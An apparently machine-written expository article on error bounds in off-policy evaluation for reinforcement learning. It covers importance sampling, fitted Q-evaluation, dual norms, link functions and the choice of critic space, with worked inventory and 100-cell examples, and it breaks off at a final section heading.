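# How the choice of function class affects error bounds in off-policy evaluation

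## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision policy would perform, using only records of decisions made under another policy. A hospital with years of treatment records may want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing rule, and a retailer may want to know what a new restocking rule would earn, before putting the rule into practice. The problem is part of reinforcement learning, which studies sequential decisions where an action affects later situations as well as the immediate reward. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) call off-policy evaluation a critical step in many real-world applications, and they found that the general methods of the time had either uncontrolled bias or high variance. Simulation is often not a practical alternative. In *Offline Reinforcement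 Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) note that an accurate simulator is hard to build when the environment includes patients, students or customers.

An estimate of this kind is of little use without a bound on its error. Such bounds depend on the set of functions from which the analyst picks an estimated value function and on the set of test functions the analyst uses to check it. Both sets enter the bounds through a single identity for the error, which needs a few definitions first.

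### The decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a distribution for the starting state and, for each state-action pair, distributions for the reward and next state. "Markov" means that the reward and next state depend only on the current state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by a behaviour policy to estimate the value of a target policy π. This value, J(π), is the expected sum of the target policy's rewards, where the reward at step h is weighted by γ^(h−1) for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The sum of these weights is the time constant C, which equals 1/(1−γ) when the horizon is infinite.

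Take a shop that sells one product. Each morning the shelf is either empty or stocked, and the shopkeeper either orders or waits. An order always leaves the shelf stocked the next morning. A stocked day earns 1, less 0.5 for storage if the shopkeeper also orders, and an empty day earns nothing. If the shopkeeper waits on a stocked day, the shelf is empty the next morning with probability one half. The shop starts empty, and γ is 0.5, so C is 2. The target policy is to order when the shelf is empty and wait when it is stocked. The log comes from a long period in which the shopkeeper tossed a fair coin every morning. (For a larger case of the same sort, Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, uses a simulated inventory problem with 480 logged transitions from a completely random policy.)

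The Q-function of the target policy, Q^π, gives for each state-action pair the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following the target policy afterwards. It satisfies a consistency condition. For any function Q on state-action pairs, the Bellman operator B produces a new function,

(BQ)(s, a) = expected value of r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the target policy's action there. Q^π is the one function that B leaves unchanged. For any other candidate, the difference Q − BQ is the Bellman residual, a function that is positive where the candidate is too high relative to what it implies one step later, and negative where it is too low.

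The data distribution μ gives the frequency of each state-action pair in the log. The occupancy ν gives the frequency of each pair under the target policy, with later steps discounted and the total scaled to one. The density ratio w is ν divided by μ, and it exists only if the log includes every pair that the target policy visits. If the shopkeeper had never ordered on an empty day, no amount of logged data would show the effect of such an order.

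| State and action | Reward | Next morning | Q^π | μ | ν | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, order | 0 | Stocked | 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Empty, wait | 0 | Empty | 0.4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocked, order | 0.5 | Stocked | 1.3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocked, wait | 1 | Either, with equal chance | 1.6 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Since the shop starts empty and the target policy then orders, J(π) is 0.8.

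### Weighting trajectories and weighting visits

Importance sampling is the most direct correction for the change of policy. It multiplies the total reward of each logged trajectory by the trajectory's probability under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, leaving a product of one action-probability ratio per step. The average of these weighted rewards is unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the shop, each day contributes a factor of 2 if the coin agreed with the target policy and 0 if it did not. After H days, one trajectory in 2^H has weight 2^H and the rest have weight zero, so the weight has mean 1 and variance 2^H − 1. For a 30-day evaluation, fewer than one logged month in a billion contributes anything. Jiang and Xie give an even smaller example, with one state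 and two actions, and a general bound. If the single-step ratio never exceeds A, the error from n trajectories is of order √(A^H/n) times the largest possible total reward. Discounting helps only when γ is small, because the number of steps that matter is roughly 1/(1−γ), which is 2 in the shop but 100 when γ is 0.99. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), by Liu, Li and colleagues, named this problem the curse of horizon. Refinements such as normalising the weights often lower the variance, but in general the exponential dependence remains.

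Their remedy is to weight single visits instead of whole trajectories. J(π) equals C times the average reward under ν, so it also equals C times the average of w·r under μ. For the shop, this gives 2 × 1/3 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.8, the correct value. The weights involve no product over days, so the largest weight is 3.6 and the mean squared weight is 2.64, however long the log. Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with states arranged on a circle, where the behaviour policy mostly steps clockwise and the target policy mostly counterclockwise. Trajectory weights explode, yet by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the only correction needed is a single-step action ratio. The Markov property makes this possible. A lower bound in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) implies that the curse of horizon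 is inevitable without that property, except in special cases such as policies that grow ever more alike. Within a Markov decision process, variance polynomial in the horizon is attainable. However, w depends on the transition probabilities as well as the two policies, so the analyst must estimate it or find a method that doesn't need it.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates Q^π through repeated regression. The analyst chooses a value class, which is a set of functions such as linear functions or neural networks, and starts from Q₀ = 0. For each logged transition (s, a, r, s′), the analyst computes the target r + γ·Q₀(s′, π(s′)), then uses least squares to find the function Q₁ in the value class that best predicts these targets from (s, a). The next round uses Q₁ in the targets to produce Q₂. This continues for as many rounds as the horizon has steps, or until the truncation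 error is negligible. The estimate of J(π) is the average of the last function over starting states and the target policy's actions there. The method works because least-squares regression estimates a conditional expectation and BQ is the conditional expectation of the targets given (s, a), so each round approximately applies B.

With unlimited data and a value class that contains every function on the four pairs, the shop's estimates start at 0, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.719 and converge to 0.8. With a class of constants only, they converge to the wrong value, 1.0. A restricted class can also make the iteration diverge, even when the class contains Q^π. Each regression finds the closest function under the data distribution, but B reliably shrinks errors only in other norms, such as the largest error over all pairs. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (Van der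 Laan and Kallus, 2025) traces the method's instability to this mismatch.

### The error identity

Fitted Q-evaluation or another procedure can produce a candidate Q. Averaging Q over starting states and the target policy's actions in those states gives J(Q), an estimate of the policy's true value J(π). The error of this estimate is |J(Q) − J(π)|.

Let P_h be the distribution of the state-action pair at step h under the target policy. If (s, a) follows P_h, then (s′, π(s′)) follows P_(h+1). Hence the average of Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) under P_h is the average of Q under P_h less γ times its average under P_(h+1). Multiply by γ^(h−1) and add over all steps. Every term except the first cancels against its neighbour, and for a bounded Q the leftover at the far end vanishes. The term that survives is the average of Q under P₁, which is J(Q). Since the discounted sum over steps is C times an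 average under ν,

J(Q) = C·E_ν[Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, π(s′))].

The true value is J(π) = C·E_ν[r]. Subtracting it, and using w to move from ν to μ, gives

J(Q) − J(π) = C·E_ν[Q − BQ] = C·E_μ[w·(Q − BQ)].

The policy-value error equals C times the average, over the logged data, of the density ratio times the Bellman residual. Miyaguchi proves the identity in this form, as do Jiang and Xie. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give it with the value scaled by 1−γ and the residual's sign reversed. The equation for J(Q), rewritten as an expectation under μ, holds for every Q when w is the true density ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, describe how minimax methods estimate w by seeking a function that nearly satisfies this equation for a class of test functions.

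A candidate for the shop shows the arithmetic.

| State and action | Q | BQ | Residual | w | μ × w × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, order | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Empty, wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocked, order | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocked, wait | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.08 |

The last column adds up to 0.10, and multiplying by C gives 0.2. This matches the error computed directly, since J(Q), the candidate's entry for ordering on an empty day, is 1.0 and the true value is 0.8. The largest residual, 0.6, has no effect because the target policy never orders on a stocked day. The two residuals that count have opposite signs and partly cancel. A candidate can therefore have sizeable residuals and still give an accurate policy value.

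For a finite horizon of H steps, the same cancellation applies to the successive functions that fitted Q-evaluation produces. Miyaguchi shows that the estimate's error is a discounted sum of the one-round regression errors, Q_k − BQ_(k−1), each averaged over the state-action pairs that the target policy visits at one step. The order is reversed, so the last regression's error is averaged over the first step's pairs and the first regression's error over the last step's. Each step h has its own density ratio, w_h, in place of the single w.

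### Norms and Hölder's inequality

The identity is exact, but the analyst cannot compute it because w is unknown and BQ is an expectation over unknown transitions. To get a bound, the analyst separates the two factors and measures the size of each with one of three common norms, all taken under μ. The L1 norm ‖f‖₁ is the average absolute value of f, the L2 norm ‖f‖₂ is the square root of the average square, and the supremum norm ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute value over the pairs that μ includes. The residual in the table has L1 norm 0.32, L2 norm 0.39 and supremum norm 0.6. For the density ratio, these norms are 1, 1.62 and 3.6. The density ratio's L1 norm is always 1 because ν is a probability distribution. Because μ is also a probability distribution, the L1 norm of any function is never larger than its L2 norm, which is never larger than its supremum norm.

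Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by a product of norms: |E_μ[f·g]| ≤ ‖f‖_p·‖g‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting p = q = 2 gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and setting p = 1 requires q = ∞. Applying Hölder's inequality to the error identity gives three bounds on the same error of 0.2. The middle column below uses the candidate from the table. The right-hand column uses the same candidate, but with its entry for ordering on a stocked day lowered from 1.8 to 1.2. This change makes that residual zero and leaves the error at 0.2.

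| Bound on the policy-value error | Candidate in the table | With the irrelevant residual removed |
|---|---|---|
| C·‖w‖₁·‖Q − BQ‖∞ | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| C·‖w‖₂·‖Q − BQ‖₂ | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| C·‖w‖∞·‖Q − BQ‖₁ | 2.28 | 0.84 |

All three bounds are loose because norms don't account for cancellation between positive and negative terms or for the state-action pairs that the target policy avoids. Removing a residual that doesn't affect the error at least halves each bound. It also changes which bound is tightest, so no pairing of norms is best for every candidate. In each formula, however, a smaller norm on w comes with a larger norm on the residual. The L1 norm of w is as small as it can be, but the bound then depends on the largest residual anywhere, which is very hard to estimate from data when there are many states.

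### Two function classes

Each of these bounds relies on a set of test functions, or critics. Testing a candidate with a critic f means computing the average under μ of f times the candidate's Bellman residual. For Q^π, the result is zero with every critic. For any candidate, the policy-value error is C times the result with w as the critic. Because w is unknown, the analyst considers a whole set of critics and hopes it contains w, a multiple of w or something close to it. A critic space is a normed space of such functions, and the largest result over critics of norm at most one is the dual norm of the residual. This is the residual's supremum norm for critics with the L1 norm, and its L2 norm for critics with the L2 norm.

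One critic space is more expressive than another when its norm is smaller, so that more functions have norm at most one. By this definition, the L1 space is more expressive than the L2 space, and the density ratio has a smaller norm in L1. Enlarging the set of critics can raise the largest test result but cannot lower it, and the set of candidates stays the same.

The value class plays a different role from the critic class, and making it more expressive means adding candidates to choose from. In the shop example, suppose the value class contains only constants, Q = c. The implied policy value is then c, so c = 0.8 is exactly right, even though no constant resembles Q^π. Using w as the only critic gives this answer, because the w-weighted average residual is zero at c = 0.8. Uehara and colleagues give a general version of this example. If the only critic is instead the constant function 1,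 the average residual is zero at c = 1.0, which is too high by 0.2. Expanding the critic class to every function of L2 norm at most one still gives c = 1.0 as the best constant. The largest test result there is 0.41, which shows a misfit that no constant can remove.

Suppose the value class contains every function on the four pairs, and the constant function 1 is still the only critic. The candidate with entries 1.0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.4, in the order of the tables, passes the test because its residuals average to zero under μ, but it is still wrong by 0.2. The value class contains the right answer, but the single critic does not rule out this wrong one.

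Methods also differ in when they use the two classes. Fitted Q-evaluation needs only a value class to produce an estimate, and Miyaguchi uses the critic space afterwards to bound the error and choose among fitted candidates. The minimax methods of Uehara and colleagues use both classes at once, choosing the candidate whose worst test result is smallest. These methods require weaker assumptions about the value class than fitted Q-evaluation does, but they add assumptions about the critics. A larger value class is not always safer for fitted Q-evaluation. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that adding functions never removes the true value function from the class, but it can add functions whose Bellman updates fall outside it.

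## The general error bound: a dual norm and a link function

Hölder's inequality gives a useful bound only if the norm of the density ratio is finite and not too large. The average of w is always 1, but its other norms can be enormous when the target policy regularly visits situations that the log rarely includes. With infinitely many states, they can be infinite. Miyaguchi (2022) proves a more general bound, which includes the Hölder bounds as special cases and can hold even when w has infinite norm. For a critic space F and a candidate Q, it has the form

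|J(Q) − J(π)| ≤ Ψ_F(‖Q − BQ‖_F*).

The quantity in brackets is the dual norm of the Bellman residual. It depends on the candidate, and the analyst can try to estimate it from the log. The function Ψ_F, called the link function, depends on w and is the same for every candidate. The mismatch between the target policy and the log therefore enters the bound only through Ψ_F.

### Dual norm, link function and precriterion

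In symbols, the dual norm of a residual g is

‖g‖_F* = sup of E_μ[f·g] over all f with ‖f‖_F ≤ 1.

Dividing any critic by its norm gives a critic of norm one, so E_μ[f·g] ≤ ‖f‖_F·‖g‖_F* for every f in F. This is Hölder's inequality with a general space in place of L1 or L2. If F is L∞ with the supremum norm, the dual norm of the residual is its L1 norm.

Testing with critics suits logged data. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) point out that each logged transition gives an observable quantity, Q(s, a) − r − γ·Q(s′, π(s′)), whose expected value given (s, a) is the Bellman residual. Multiplying this quantity by a critic's value f(s, a) and averaging over the log gives an unbiased estimate of that critic's test result, whereas squaring it adds variance from the random next state.

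A link function is nondecreasing, concave and zero at zero. Because it is nondecreasing, a candidate with a smaller dual norm never has a worse guarantee. A candidate that passes every test has no policy-value error, because the function is zero at zero. Since the function is also concave, halving the dual norm cuts the bound by at most half.

The precriterion is the number that the analyst feeds into the link function. For a single candidate over an infinite horizon, it is just the dual norm of the residual. Fitted Q-evaluation over H steps produces a sequence of functions, and the precriterion is then the discounted average of their dual-norm errors:

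(1/C)·Σ γ^(h−1)·‖Q_(H−h+1) − BQ_(H−h)‖_F*, summed over h = 1, …, H.

The last regression has the largest weight.

### Proof of the bound

Take the infinite-horizon case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a candidate Q between 0 and C. Then BQ lies between 0 and 1 + γC, which equals C, so the residual g = Q − BQ is never larger than C in absolute value. By the error identity, the policy-value error is C·|E_μ[w·g]|. Now choose any critic f in F and split w into f and a remainder:

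E_μ[w·g] = E_μ[f·g] + E_μ[(w − f)·g].

The first term is at most ‖f‖_F·‖g‖_F* in absolute value, by the definition of the dual norm. The second is at most the L1 norm of the remainder times the largest residual, and so at most C·‖w − f‖₁. Together,

|J(Q) − J(π)| ≤ C·{C·‖w − f‖₁ + ‖g‖_F*·‖f‖_F}.

The left side does not involve f, so the inequality also holds for the infimum of the right side over all f. This gives Miyaguchi's infinite-horizon result, Lemma 14 of the 2022 paper, with

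Ψ_F(y) = C·inf over f of {C·‖w − f‖₁ + y·‖f‖_F}.

For each fixed f, the expression is a line in y with slope C·‖f‖_F. The infimum of nondecreasing lines is nondecreasing and concave. At y = 0, only the remainder is left, and its infimum is zero if functions in F can approximate w arbitrarily well in the L1 norm.

The critic f is used only in the proof, so the analyst never has to find it. But calculating Ψ_F requires knowing something about w. The bound can still help rank candidates without that knowledge, because the same link function applies to all of them and the candidate with the smallest precriterion therefore has the smallest bound.

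Splitting w into f and a remainder can make the bound much smaller. Suppose one state-action pair accounts for one in 10,000 logged transitions but 1% of the target policy's visits, and that the target policy's visits are proportional to the log everywhere else. Then w is 100 at the rare pair and about 0.99 at all the others. Suppose also that the absolute residuals are at most 1 and average 0.01. With the L∞ critic space and the factors of C left out, setting f = w gives a bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is no better than assuming the largest residual everywhere. Setting f = 0.99 everywhere gives a critic term of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The remainder applies the largest residual only to the rare pair, and its L1 norm is about 0.0001 × 99, also 0.0099, so the total bound is about 0.02.

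Miyaguchi's Proposition 1 is the version for fitted Q-evaluation over a finite horizon. The same split works at each step. Pick a critic f_h for each step's density ratio w_h, with no critic's norm above some number t. Step h then contributes at most γ^(h−1) times the sum of C·‖w_h − f_h‖₁ and t times that step's dual-norm error. Adding over the steps gives

C·{C × (discounted average of ‖w_h − f_h‖₁) + t × (precriterion)}.

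Minimising over t and the critics again gives a nondecreasing concave function of one number, the precriterion. For the argument to work, each Q_k must stay between 0 and the largest discounted reward obtainable in k steps, so that no regression error exceeds C.

### The link function as a K-functional

Interpolation theory, a branch of functional analysis, studies spaces that lie between two given normed spaces. Its basic tool is Peetre's K-functional, which measures how cheaply one can split a function between the two:

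K(t, w; X, Y) = inf of {‖u‖_X + t·‖v‖_Y} over all u and v with u + v = w.

Taking a factor of C outside the braces shows that the link function is a K-functional in y, up to scaling:

Ψ_F(y) = C²·K(y/C, w; L1, F).

Miyaguchi does not use this name, but it makes several known facts about K-functionals available. One is an exact formula for the L∞ critic space. Among functions that never exceed a level t, the closest to w in the L1 norm is w clipped at t. Choosing the best level gives

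Ψ_L∞(y) = C² × (the largest share of the target policy's visits that can fall within a share y/C of the log).

The most damaging residual with L1 norm y equals C on the pairs where w is largest and zero elsewhere, so it covers a share y/C of the log. In the example with the rare pair, the 1% of the log where w is largest contains the rare pair, which accounts for 1% of the visits, and other pairs that account for just under another 1%. The formula therefore gives 0.02 again, so no other choice of f would improve on the constant 0.99.

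If w is in F, setting f = w gives Ψ_F(y) ≤ C·‖w‖_F·y, a bound proportional to the residual. If w is not in F, the link function can rise much more steeply near zero. Suppose w is unbounded but has a finite L2 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a share α of the log accounts for at most ‖w‖₂·√α of the target policy's visits. The L∞ link function is therefore at most C²·‖w‖₂·√(y/C), and halving the residual's L1 norm reduces this bound by 29%. Interpolation theory classifies functions by the power of t that bounds their K-functional, and here that power measures coverage. It is 1 when w is in L∞ and at least one half when w has a finite L2 norm.

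The K-functional is also a supremum. With finitely many state-action pairs, convex duality gives

Ψ_F(y) = C × (the largest E_μ[w·g] over all g with |g| ≤ C and ‖g‖_F* ≤ y).

So an analyst who knew w and only those two limits on the residual could not get a smaller bound from the error identity. The bound can still be loose, because some functions g within those limits are not the residual of any candidate between 0 and C. For example, a residual of C everywhere would imply an error of C², but the error cannot exceed C because the estimated and true values both lie between 0 and C. When γ is 0.99, C² is 10,000 and C is 100. The bound is informative only if the dual norm is small enough to bring Ψ_F below C.

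*Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026) uses a simpler special case in which the critic class contains all functions. The method divides the test result for f by a measure of f's size that is never allowed to fall below 1. The largest such ratio equals the L2 norm of the residual, and the floor on the divisor prevents infinite variance without adding bias. The resulting guarantee multiplies the residual and the estimation error by a single coefficient. It is linear in the residual, like the 2022 bound with L2 critics and f = w, so the 2022 bound is still the one to use for a general critic space.

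### Why expressiveness has a price

Consider two critic spaces F and G with ‖f‖_F ≥ ‖f‖_G for every function f, where a function outside a space counts as having infinite norm. G is then the more expressive space. Every critic of norm at most one in F also qualifies in G, so

‖g‖_F* ≤ ‖g‖_G* for every residual g,

and the same inequality holds for the precriterion, which averages dual norms. For the link functions, compare the two expressions inside the infimum. For every f and every y ≥ 0,

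C·‖w − f‖₁ + y·‖f‖_F ≥ C·‖w − f‖₁ + y·‖f‖_G.

Taking the infimum of both sides gives Ψ_F(y) ≥ Ψ_G(y). The space with the larger norm has the smaller precriterion and the larger link function. Miyaguchi uses this monotonicity to compare selection criteria built on different critic spaces.

The L1 space is at one end of this scale. Splitting w can't give a value below its own L1 norm, which is 1, so the link function is C·y for any y up to C and doesn't depend on w. A log that barely overlaps with the target policy therefore has the same link function as a perfectly matched one, provided that it includes every pair the target policy visits. The difficulty is entirely in controlling the precriterion, which is the largest residual anywhere in the log.

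Neither inequality determines which space gives the better final bound, because the space with the larger link function has the smaller dual norm. Sometimes the two effects cancel exactly. If G has the same functions as F but assigns each one half the norm, every dual norm doubles, but so does the argument at which the link function reaches any given value. The bound stays the same, even though G is more expressive by definition. It changes only if the new norm changes the size of some critics relative to others.

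This trade-off exists even with unlimited data, and limited data adds a separate difficulty. Van der Laan and colleagues note that a restrictive critic class may fail to distinguish between candidates, while a richer one makes estimation and computation harder.

### One hundred cells

Suppose the logged data is uniform over 100 state-action pairs, and the target policy visits ten of them equally often. The density ratio w is 10 for those ten pairs and 0 for the other 90, so its L1, L2 and supremum norms are 1, 3.16 and 10. If we leave out C, the true error is the absolute value of the average of w times the residual. Setting f = w bounds this error by the norm of w times the dual norm of the residual.

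| Residual | True error | L1 critics | L2 critics | L∞ critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one visited cell, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 in every cell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 1 |
| 1 in one visited cell, 0.1 in the other 99 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.446 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 in each visited cell, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in five visited cells, −1 in the other five, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

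No critic space gives the smallest bound for every residual. For the isolated residual in the top row, the dual norm is 1 for L1 critics, 0.1 for L2 critics and 0.01 for L∞ critics. Each step towards a less expressive space divides the dual norm by 10 but multiplies the norm of w by only 3.16, so L∞ critics give the smallest bound. The evenly spread residual in the second row has a dual norm of 0.1 in all three spaces, so the bound is smallest for L1 critics, which have the smallest norm of w. L2 critics give the smallest bound for the third residual, which has both a peak and a diffuse part.

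The difference comes from how large a critic in each unit ball can be on a single cell. If a critic is zero everywhere else, its value on that cell can reach 100 under the L1 norm, 10 under the L2 norm and 1 under the supremum norm. L1 critics can therefore multiply the error in a single cell by 100, even if the target policy never visits it.

Each bound is exact under a different condition. With L1 critics, the residual must have the same sign and reach its largest absolute value in every visited cell. With L2 critics, it must be proportional to w. With L∞ critics, it must have one sign and be zero wherever w is below its maximum. The fourth residual meets all three conditions, and the fifth shows how loose all three bounds are because they don't account for cancellation.

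The choice of space also affects which candidate looks better. Suppose one candidate has the isolated residual and another has the evenly spread residual. The supremum norm of the residual is ten times smaller for the second candidate, and the L1 norm is ten times smaller for the first. The L2 norm is the same for both, as is the true error. An analyst who ranks candidates by precriterion therefore decides, by choosing F, which kind of residual to penalise most.

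Each bound is valid, so an analyst who knew all the norms could use the smallest of the three. In practice, w is unknown, and sampling error affects each estimated residual norm differently.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires the density ratio to exist, so the log must include every pair that the target policy visits. Van der Laan and colleagues also assume this condition, called absolute continuity. It can fail unnoticed. For example, clinicians may have followed an unrecorded rule against high doses, while the target policy draws doses from a normal distribution and so sometimes exceeds any limit.

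The split shows how much such a gap can loosen the bound. Suppose a share ε of the target policy's discounted visits falls on pairs that the log never includes. The residual there can be as large as C, and no test on the log will detect it. Treating those visits as part of the remainder adds C²·ε to the bound, however small the precriterion is. Once ε reaches 1/C, which is 1% when γ = 0.99, this term alone is as large as C and the bound is worthless. The estimate can be this poor in practice, because the first step of an infinite trajectory has exactly a share 1/C of the discounted weight. If the log never includes the target policy's first action, the candidate's value for that action can be anything between 0 and C, and so can the estimate of J(π).

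The assumption of a bounded range is easier to satisfy but easier to overlook. Miyaguchi states the infinite-horizon lemma for all Q, although its proof requires residuals no larger than C. Without that limit, the lemma is false. Setting f = 0 shows that the link function never exceeds C², which is 4 in the shop example. Adding 5 to every entry of the shop's true Q-function gives a candidate with a residual of 2.5 everywhere and a policy-value error of 5. The analyst can avoid the problem by clipping candidates to the range from 0 to C, which moves no entry further from its true value. Alternatively, the analyst can replace the C inside the braces with M, a known limit on the absolute residual.

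A proof that doesn't split w needs no such limit, because it leaves no remainder. *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026), an analysis of a method for training diffusion-model policies, includes a proof of this kind. It repeatedly substitutes the Bellman equation into itself, which expresses Q − Q^π as a discounted sum of residuals at later and later steps. It then assumes that, at every step, the mean squared residual under the target policy is at most a constant K times the mean squared residual in the log. The result is

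‖Q − Q^π‖₂ ≤ C·√K·‖Q − BQ‖₂,

where the norm on the left is taken under the evaluation distribution and the norm on the right under the log. This controls the mean squared error of the Q-function, so it can rule out candidates whose errors merely cancel in the policy value. In exchange, it assumes much more about coverage. Miyaguchi's argument gives a finite bound for bounded candidates even when no finite K exists.

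The remaining premise is that F is dense in L1, meaning that functions in F can approximate any function with a finite L1 norm as closely as desired. L2 and L∞ both have this property. Without it, the link function may start above zero, at C² times the L1 distance from w to F. In the shop, no constant is closer to w than zero, which is at distance 1. A critic space of constants therefore has a bound of 4 even when the residual averages to zero.

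The proof only requires F to approximate one function, the true w, so F need not be dense. Density is a way to ensure this approximation when w is unknown. The function F must approximate also depends on which error the analyst wants to control. For the mean squared error of the Q-function under the log, van der Laan and colleagues show that the candidate's own error, Q − Q^π, can replace w as the ideal critic, under a condition on the Bellman operator.

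Density guarantees that the bound shrinks to zero with the precriterion, but not how quickly. Suppose that, for small α, the largest share of the target policy's visits that can fall within a fraction α of the log is proportional to α^0.1. The L∞ link function is then proportional to y^0.1, so halving the bound requires a residual about a thousand times smaller.

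## L1 and L2: worst-case error against average squared error

Miyaguchi describes L1 as the most expressive choice of critic space. Its dual norm is the supremum norm. With infinitely many state-action pairs, this has to be the essential supremum, the smallest number that the absolute residual exceeds only on a set of probability zero under μ.

### The L1 link function

The formula C·y for the L1 link function, which holds for y up to C, comes from a short calculation. Let e be ‖w − f‖₁, the distance from the density ratio to a critic f. Since ‖w‖₁ = 1, the triangle inequality gives ‖f‖₁ ≥ 1 − e. When e is between 0 and 1,

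C·‖w − f‖₁ + y·‖f‖₁ ≥ C·e + y·(1 − e).

The right side is a weighted average of C and y, so it is at least the smaller of the two. When e is above 1, the first term on the left already exceeds C. The critic f = w gives exactly y, and f = 0 gives exactly C. Multiplying by the C outside the braces gives

Ψ_L1(y) = C·min(C, y).

The formula is the same for a finite horizon, because each step's density ratio also has L1 norm 1 and the discount weights add up to C.

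Miyaguchi's 2022 paper gives this link function as y, without the factor C. That doesn't follow from the definition in the paper's proof, and it is too small to be a valid bound. In the shop example, adding 0.2 to every entry of the true Q-function makes each residual 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the policy-value error 0.2. C·y equals that error exactly, while y is only 0.1. The formula without C would be right for policy values divided by C, a scaling that some papers use. The omission doesn't affect the paper's algorithms, since none of them uses L1 critics.

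Although the L1 link function doesn't depend on w, poor coverage still matters. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), the paper that introduced fitted Q-evaluation, has an example with a chain of states. One action moves one state forward, the other returns to the start, and only the last state has a reward. The target policy always moves forward. If the chain has 20 states and the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, reaching the end takes 19 forward moves in a row, which happens about once in 500,000 attempts. The analyst therefore has almost no data on the residual at the one state with a reward.

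### Why the largest residual is hard to estimate

Suppose a candidate's residual is C on a share ε of the log's distribution and zero elsewhere. A log of n independent transitions misses that share with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is 62% for ε = 0.001 and n = 480. The analyst then cannot tell this candidate from one with zero residual, although their supremum norms are C and 0. With continuous states, ε can be arbitrarily small, so no sample size is large enough to tell them apart reliably in every environment. The L2 norm of the same residual is C·√ε, or about 0.03·C, so missing it is a much smaller error in that norm.

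Noise can make the Bellman residual look larger than it is, even when the log covers every pair well. The temporal-difference error, Q(s, a) − r − γ·Q(s′, π(s′)), is observable, and its expected value is the Bellman residual. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common pairs with 100 visits each, and the temporal-difference error has standard deviation 1. For the true Q-function, the average error at each pair has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 0.34 in absolute value, even though every residual is zero. Their root mean square will be about 0.1, and the analyst can remove most of that by estimating the noise variance and subtracting it. There is no equally simple correction for the maximum.

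If the residual is smooth, its L2 norm bounds its supremum norm, but this bound shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Suppose the residual Q − BQ changes no faster than a fixed rate, and μ has a density bounded away from zero on a d-dimensional cube. If the absolute residual reaches M at some point, it stays above M/2 over a region whose probability is at least of order M^d. The mean squared residual is then at least of order M^(d+2), so the supremum norm is at most of order ‖Q − BQ‖₂^(2/(d+2)). In ten dimensions, halving this bound requires an L2 norm 64 times smaller.

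The same difficulty arises when estimating the whole distribution of a policy's total reward instead of its mean. Hong, Qi and Wong (2025) observe in *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* that much of the theory for this problem relies on hard-to-estimate distances that take a supremum over state-action pairs. They replace these with distances that take an expectation.

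### L2 critics and the chi-square divergence

The L2 space is its own dual. The critic with the largest test result is the residual divided by its own L2 norm. Setting f = w in the link function gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again,

|J(Q) − J(π)| ≤ C·‖w‖₂·‖Q − BQ‖₂,

with the largest of the ‖w_h‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₂ when the horizon is finite. Compared with the L1 bound, C·‖Q − BQ‖∞, there is an extra factor of ‖w‖₂ but a smaller norm on the residual. The L2 bound is tighter when the largest residual is more than ‖w‖₂ times the root mean square.

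The factor ‖w‖₂ has a familiar statistical meaning. Because w averages to 1 under μ,

‖w‖₂² = 1 + E_μ[(w − 1)²],

and the last term is the chi-square divergence of ν from μ, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the target policy visits pairs exactly as often as the log does. In the shop it is 1.64. Moving one factor of w into the distribution also gives ‖w‖₂² = E_ν[w], the average density ratio over the target policy's own visits. An average can't exceed a maximum, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ √‖w‖∞.

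The gap between these two quantities can be large. In the earlier example with the rare pair, the supremum norm of w is 100, so the inequality only shows that ‖w‖₂ is at most 10. The actual value is 1.41, because the extreme ratio applies to few visits.

An analyst with an estimate of w can gauge ‖w‖₂ from the effective sample size, a common diagnostic for weighted data. It equals n times the squared average weight, divided by the average squared weight, so for the true w it is close to n/‖w‖₂² in a large log. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest discarding estimated density ratios whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of n, which correspond to L2 norms of about 10 and 4.5. Because the diagnostic is computed from the estimated ratio, it will be too high if the estimate misses a rare region where the true weight is high.

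### Concentrability in earlier work

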